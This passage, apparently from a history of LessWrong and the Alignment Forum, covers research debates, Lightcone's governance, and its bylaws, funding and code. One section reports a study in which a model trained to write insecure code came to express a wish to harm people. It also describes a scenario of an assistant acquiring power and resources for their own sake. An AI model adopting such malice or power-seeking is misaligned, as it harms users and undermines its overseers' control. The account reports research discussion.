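Shah thought the paper made this argument in much more detail than anyone had before, and said that just having the conversation in public was a vast improvement. In August 2020 an independent author, Rafael Harth, wrote a simpler explanation, which another researcher found useful to send to people instead of the original. By 2023 newcomers could be criticized for not having read the paper. One LessWrong user defended downvoting a post about training methods by saying that its author hadn't read "pretty basic material" such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

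Wentworth, an outsider drawn in by a sequence by MIRI's staff, used the sites to propose his own research programme. In "Selection Theorems" (2021), he asked what can be proved about the kind of agent that a selection process, such as evolution or machine learning, tends to produce. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called this one of the most useful directions in alignment theory because it applies directly to systems that learn.

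Ideas have also passed in both directions between pseudonymous authors and a company. In 2022 a LessWrong author called janus published "Simulators", which treats a language model as something that can imitate many characters without being any of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah developed a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog on 23 February 2026. They claimed no originality and credited janus along with several academic and independent authors.

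According to Marks and colleagues, a language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to learn how all sorts of people and fictional characters behave. The company then trains it further on conversations, which picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. The theory is meant to explain some strange experimental results. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, for example, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues say the training had made the Assistant more likely to be the kind of character who would do this, and such characters are often malicious. When the user asks for insecure code, writing it isn't evidence of malice, and models trained on those examples don't turn generally hostile.

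Anthropic's researchers posted the same work on LessWrong, where a commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. If only 1% of it were malicious, a model trained on it should remain harmless 99% of the time, and the researchers could have cited that as support. The commenter wanted them to commit to predictions before seeing the results.

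One of the authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate rather than careless, and pointed to a second experiment. After researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance giving the number of U.S. states as 38. The critic still thought that programmers wrote code as bad as the first experiment's every day, but admitted that the bird result was harder to explain away. The exchange did not refute the theory, but it left the second experiment as stronger support than the better-known first one. It is also a good example of the detailed technical criticism that Shah had found rare on the two sites.

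Other users also wrote about the theory. *LLMs roleplay characters* explains it to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and recommends both "Simulators" and Anthropic's paper. On LessWrong, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* uses the theory to compare three alignment techniques, and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is incomplete and a risky basis for making superintelligent systems safe.

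The same comment thread shows how a post by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind found a much larger audience through *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. One of its writers asked how Anthropic's theory differed from the scenario's, and pasted in the relevant passage. In the scenario, a company trains a helpful assistant and then trains it so hard on long tasks that its character gradually warps. At first it gathers information and resources to be helpful, but later it wants them for their own sake. The passage links to Turner's post on "intrinsic power-seeking" to explain how this could happen. People had viewed *AI 2027* more than 9 million times by the end of 2025, though presumably few opened that section and fewer followed the link.

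### Researchers who publish elsewhere

Anthropic published the full text of its theory on its research blog, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a shorter version for general readers on the company's main website. Posting the theory on LessWrong as well let readers argue about it in the comments. Many authors now use LessWrong this way. Of the 50 posts from February 2026, 16 linked to a version on another site, including personal newsletters, a research institute's website and *USA Today*.

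Habryka wrote in 2024 that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong. That may well be true of theory and informal argument, but much experimental work first appears in papers. Researchers can publicize these without a Forum post by putting them on arXiv, a free archive of scientific preprints, and announcing them on X. Conferences also offer academic credit, which the sites can't. Some people take part in both academic publishing and the sites. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, advises the Alignment Journal and has a profile on each site.

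In November 2018, about a month after the Forum's launch, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results to itself unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI had run the Forum's predecessor and written one of the Forum's launch sequences, so the policy removed one of the most obvious sources of technical posts. MIRI's staff kept writing informally, however. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable publishing dialogues that he would once have kept private.

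Other researchers stay away because of the posts themselves. One commenter on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* read almost none of the AI posts and so visited less often. Most seemed familiar at a glance, and without references the commenter couldn't tell which contained anything new. Another reader, a regular since the relaunch, found the predictions of doom so distressing that they hid the AI tag and considered blocking the whole site. A third came almost entirely for the AI posts, but thought a serious, mostly unresolved gap remained between LessWrong and mainstream machine learning.

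Independent researchers had mixed feelings too. In a comment on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 50-year-old who had never read the Sequences, and didn't intend to, warned that one could see the two sites as a place open to every new idea or, about as accurately, as "a social media hang-out".

People who want to change the sites disagree about how. In the thread under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one user wanted newcomers to know most of the Sequences before they took part. The user said they would then comment more and expected others, including Turner, to do the same. Someone else suggested adding a second, lower section to the Forum for posts that met only LessWrong's standard. This would give beginners a more professional-looking place to show their work and let LessWrong push AI posts further down its frontpage.

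Also in 2023, a user questioned whether people should have to read the Sequences before posting about interpretability on the Forum. The stricter rules seemed to require this, because everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. A member of the LessWrong team answered that the Forum "was never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion". The team member said that almost everyone in the field had read the Sequences when the Forum opened, and that the founders had wanted some public place to talk. Now that the field was much bigger, the team member rather wished there were another forum, which would give LessWrong more freedom to shape its own culture. The team member also preferred to read about interpretability from people who knew the Sequences or had learned probability, causality and the philosophy of science elsewhere.

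The comment doesn't fit well with what the team had told the public. In the 2021 FAQ, the team called the Forum "a single online hub for researchers to discuss all ideas" about aligning very powerful AI, and hoped it would become the field's main place to publish, its archive and its library. The founders had also complained in 2018 that researchers from different organisations had no shared site. The comment is better evidence that the team's ambitions had shrunk by 2023 than of its original aims.

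The team member expected changes within months, and mentioned renaming the Forum, starting a broader, more independent one, or shutting the Forum down and letting others fill the gap. At the end of 2025 the Forum was still running under its old name. In another discussion, a user proposed a site that would show every LessWrong post about AI and let anyone write for it, so that people interested only in AI would have somewhere to go. Someone on the team replied that this might make sense one day, and that they were "not super enthused" with the Forum as it stood.

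## Who owns, funds and controls the sites

Lightcone Infrastructure runs both sites, so it would decide whether to rename, replace or close the Forum. Alexandros had blamed the old site's decline on the lack of a clear owner. The relaunch settled who does the work, but the legal rights are still divided between MIRI, Lightcone and the authors.

### Address, content and code

MIRI owns the lesswrong.com address. Authors keep the copyright in their writing and license it to MIRI for use on the site. Lightcone employs the programmers and moderators, pays for hosting and presumably owns the code its staff write.

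Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong user, worked this out and pointed out that it gives MIRI a last resort. In a serious enough dispute, MIRI could keep the address and the writing and find another team to run the site. Wei Dai suggested that the new team could write its own software or license GreaterWrong. But GreaterWrong is only an interface, so the team would probably have to build the rest, and it would also need people willing to moderate. MIRI is therefore unlikely to use this power over an ordinary disagreement about a ban or a ranking formula.

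### From project to independent nonprofit

The relaunch began as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's page on the organization. By then, according to the EA Forum, the team was also working on other projects for the wider community. One was a shared office in Berkeley. The team announced in March 2023 that the office would close.

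After changing its name, the team still relied on the Center as its fiscal sponsor, which means the project operated under the Center's charitable status. In an application on the *Lightcone Infrastructure* page of Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Habryka described a new charity that he would run. Many of the staff would move with him, and others would stay at the Center and work for the new charity under contract, at least at first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sits on the Center's board, has since said some ties remain.

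### Who can dismiss Habryka

During an argument about moderation, Habryka wrote that LessWrong was approximately his forum. Wei Dai wondered what that meant, since nonprofits usually have a board, and looked up the documents Lightcone had filed with the State of California. The exchange that followed probably dates from late 2025, because Wei Dai checked his reading of them with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November.

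The bylaws named Habryka as Lightcone's sole member, which gave him the power to choose its directors. He also had "the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause". Because the board could have as few as one director, he could dismiss everyone else and govern alone.

Habryka replied that Lightcone had an ordinary three-person board, made up of himself, Graves and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He quoted a passage that makes every director a member, which would let the other two outvote him. Wei Dai accepted this, then noticed that Habryka had left out the start of the sentence, which limits the rule to cases where the existing members die, resign or become incapacitated without naming a successor.

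Under Wei Dai's interpretation, Graves and Kokotajlo could dismiss Habryka as chief executive, but he could then remove them as directors and rehire himself. This surprised Habryka, who had assumed that they could dismiss him and that he could not dismiss them, and had told them so when he asked them to join.

Wei Dai suggested that Habryka make all three directors members, either by resigning as member without naming a successor or by naming the three as successors and then resigning. Habryka thought he could instead add the other two by amending the bylaws, and promised to look into it that week or the next. The thread does not show whether he changed anything, and Wei Dai's amended post still describes the power as real but unintended.

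When Habryka banned Achmiz in August 2025, he told users that only Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board could replace him. If Wei Dai read the bylaws correctly, the board could do so only with Habryka's consent. Habryka's openness about the mistake suggests that he meant to be accountable, but the board would most need the power to remove him if he no longer wanted to be.

Wei Dai also asked why LessWrong had gone to an organisation that one person controlled. Habryka answered that users had voted for it in 2018, and that MIRI had wanted a read-only archive. But Graves's announcement of the vote credited the work to Habryka, Arnold and Pace together. Wei Dai noted that the announcement had not mentioned how important Habryka's role would be. Users chose a new site over an archive, but they did not vote on how the site would be governed.

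### What the sites cost

Between 2020 and early 2023 Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year, leaving aside construction at Lighthaven. Lighthaven is a conference campus in Berkeley, a former hotel that Lightcone bought in November 2022 for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million more. The campus and the websites now share a budget, which makes the cost of LessWrong harder to see. Lightcone's forecast for 2025 was:

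| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1,400,000 |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| LessWrong hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1,600,000 |
| Interest on the Lighthaven loan | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,450,000** |
| Expected income from Lighthaven | $2,550,000 |
| **Left for donors to cover** | **$1,900,000** |

Habryka guessed that about 65% of the core staff's work would go into LessWrong. That comes to $910,000 in pay, or $1.03 million with hosting and subscriptions, not counting the other software staff. Advertising would cover little of this, since the site's 20 million views a year would earn $40,000 at about $2 per thousand views.

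Mikhail Samin, in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), objected to Habryka's control of the organisation and argued that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends. Habryka replied that many of the post's claims about him and Lightcone were false. Another user said the site needed only a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4 million. Habryka said that no comparable site ran so cheaply, and that forums that install standard software and skip moderation generally fail.

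The budget supports the critics only on hosting, which is about a tenth of LessWrong's estimated cost. Nearly all the rest goes to staff, whom Lightcone aims to pay about 70% of what they could earn in industry. By late 2025, their pay had fallen below that.

### The loss of the large funders

The relaunch started with $90,000. Five years later Lightcone was receiving millions, mainly from Open Philanthropy, FTX's Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The last of these advises a few donors on which grants to make. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

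Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants from September 2022, worth $4.5 million over two years. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records a further $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for all of Lightcone's other work.

After the FTX exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued to recover the grants to Lightcone, which eventually returned about half of the money and spent a further 15% of it on lawyers. Tallinn and an associated company provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until he has held back a total of $1.29 million.

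Open Philanthropy's support ended because Good Ventures, which provides most of its money, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone or almost anything else that involved building the rationality community. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Habryka attributed the decision to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. He estimated that Lightcone was left with roughly a sixth of its 2022 funding, because two of three funders that had given similar amounts had stopped and the third was giving half as much.

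Habryka also wrote that none of his former funders had come to think less of Lightcone's work. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly agreed. Rose thought both sites had done a lot of good, but said Open Philanthropy had never decided whether it would have continued the funding, or at what level. Rose also guessed that extra money would achieve less at LessWrong than at many other organisations, because users write most of what makes the site valuable.

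Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023 it relied heavily on two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each.

### The public appeals

In late 2024 Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million. Its shortfall was larger than usual because it had postponed a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven. Habryka warned that with less than $2 million it would probably have to close or make very large cuts. The appeal ended in January 2025 with just over $2.1 million from about 600 people. New grants in mid-2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund for effective altruist projects covered the postponed interest.

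Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025. About $1.7 million of that went to LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 to Lighthaven's losses for the year and $1 million to the postponed payment.

In its next appeal, in December 2025, Lightcone asked for $2 million to carry on as before and hoped to raise $3 million. It had less than a month's money in the bank, and Habryka expected to shut it down if it could not raise or secure promises of at least $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to donations, half the rate Lightcone had applied for, because of the FTX advance. According to *My 2025 donations so far*, by a donor who gave $100,000, the matching offer ran until the end of March 2026.

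By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards its $2 million goal, barely above the minimum Habryka had named. The page belongs to one donation platform, so gifts made elsewhere may bring the full total higher.

### The shared code

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism needed a new home for the Effective Altruism Forum because Trike Apps was about to stop hosting it. The Centre considered adapting standard forum software, repairing the old code and starting from scratch, but chose LessWrong's new code, mainly because the LessWrong team had already spent a year designing a site for very similar purposes and planned to keep working on it full-time. The two organisations agreed on formal support, and the Centre intended to send its improvements back to LessWrong.

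The Centre recognised the risk of depending on new software with few outside contributors and no large company behind it. One user raised another risk, that if LessWrong's karma system was harming discussion unnoticed, copying it would spread the harm to a second community.

The arrangement lasted about eight years. In June 2026 the Centre announced in *EA Forum Update* that it was writing new code. The old code had become slow to change and expensive to host, and crashes often took a long time to fix. By then the Centre had less than one full-time engineer for the site. It first moved the homepage and the post pages, which with a few minor pages account for just over 80% of traffic. It expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months, and hoped to save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year on hosting.

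Lightcone had run into the same problem in 2025. It kept its existing code but moved it to a newer framework, with AI systems making many of the changes. The work mostly made the site faster and easier to maintain. It took about eight months of staff time, and some of the staff doubted that it was worth it. At the average cost of Lightcone's core staff, that comes to about $155,000, which is more than a year of hosting and subscriptions costs.

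The Effective Altruism Forum survived for a while on less than one engineer, which supports the critics of Lightcone's budget. However, faults accumulated until the Centre preferred to start again. AI has made rewriting code cheaper, so future upkeep may cost less, but it has also increased the number of submissions that LessWrong's moderators have to read.

### One team and its donors

Having one team in charge has clear advantages over the old arrangement, in which it was unclear who was allowed to fix the software. Users know who is responsible for a ban, and Lightcone can finish work that a series of volunteers could not. But confidence in the sites now depends heavily on confidence in Habryka. The donor who gave $100,000 was motivated largely by respect for his thinking and judgement.

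Donors also cannot fund only LessWrong. In 2025 Lightcone built websites for *AI 2027*, for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and for a report on how the Democratic Party could win elections. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give again. The donor still thought LessWrong was great but was unenthusiastic about most of the newer projects, and suggested that one or two people could keep the site running while the rest of the team did something else. Habryka doubts that earmarking gifts would help, because Lightcone could spend them on LessWrong and move its other money elsewhere.

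Tallinn backs Lightcone's most important remaining institutional funder and is also a creditor. According to the FTX estate's complaint, a company he owns lent Lightcone $20 million for Lighthaven, with the property as security. The loan is Lightcone's largest debt, and Tallinn has allowed Lightcone to pay a year's interest late.

Employees of AI companies could replace some of the lost money, especially if Anthropic's shares make its staff rich. Habryka wants to limit how much Lightcone takes from them, probably to about 40% of its funding. He would exempt safety staff at Google DeepMind, whom he considers more independent. He thinks people in the same social circle tend to share opinions, and fears that Lightcone would feel pressure not to disagree with them because they could all stop giving at once. Someone replied that twenty employees who disagree with one another would be safer than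 a single foundation. Habryka agreed and said he regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy.

If funding runs out, Habryka has promised to find a suitable host for LessWrong's content, but he doesn't expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget. MIRI's rights over the domain name and the content make it fairly easy to preserve existing writing. Keeping the discussion going would require another team and other donors.
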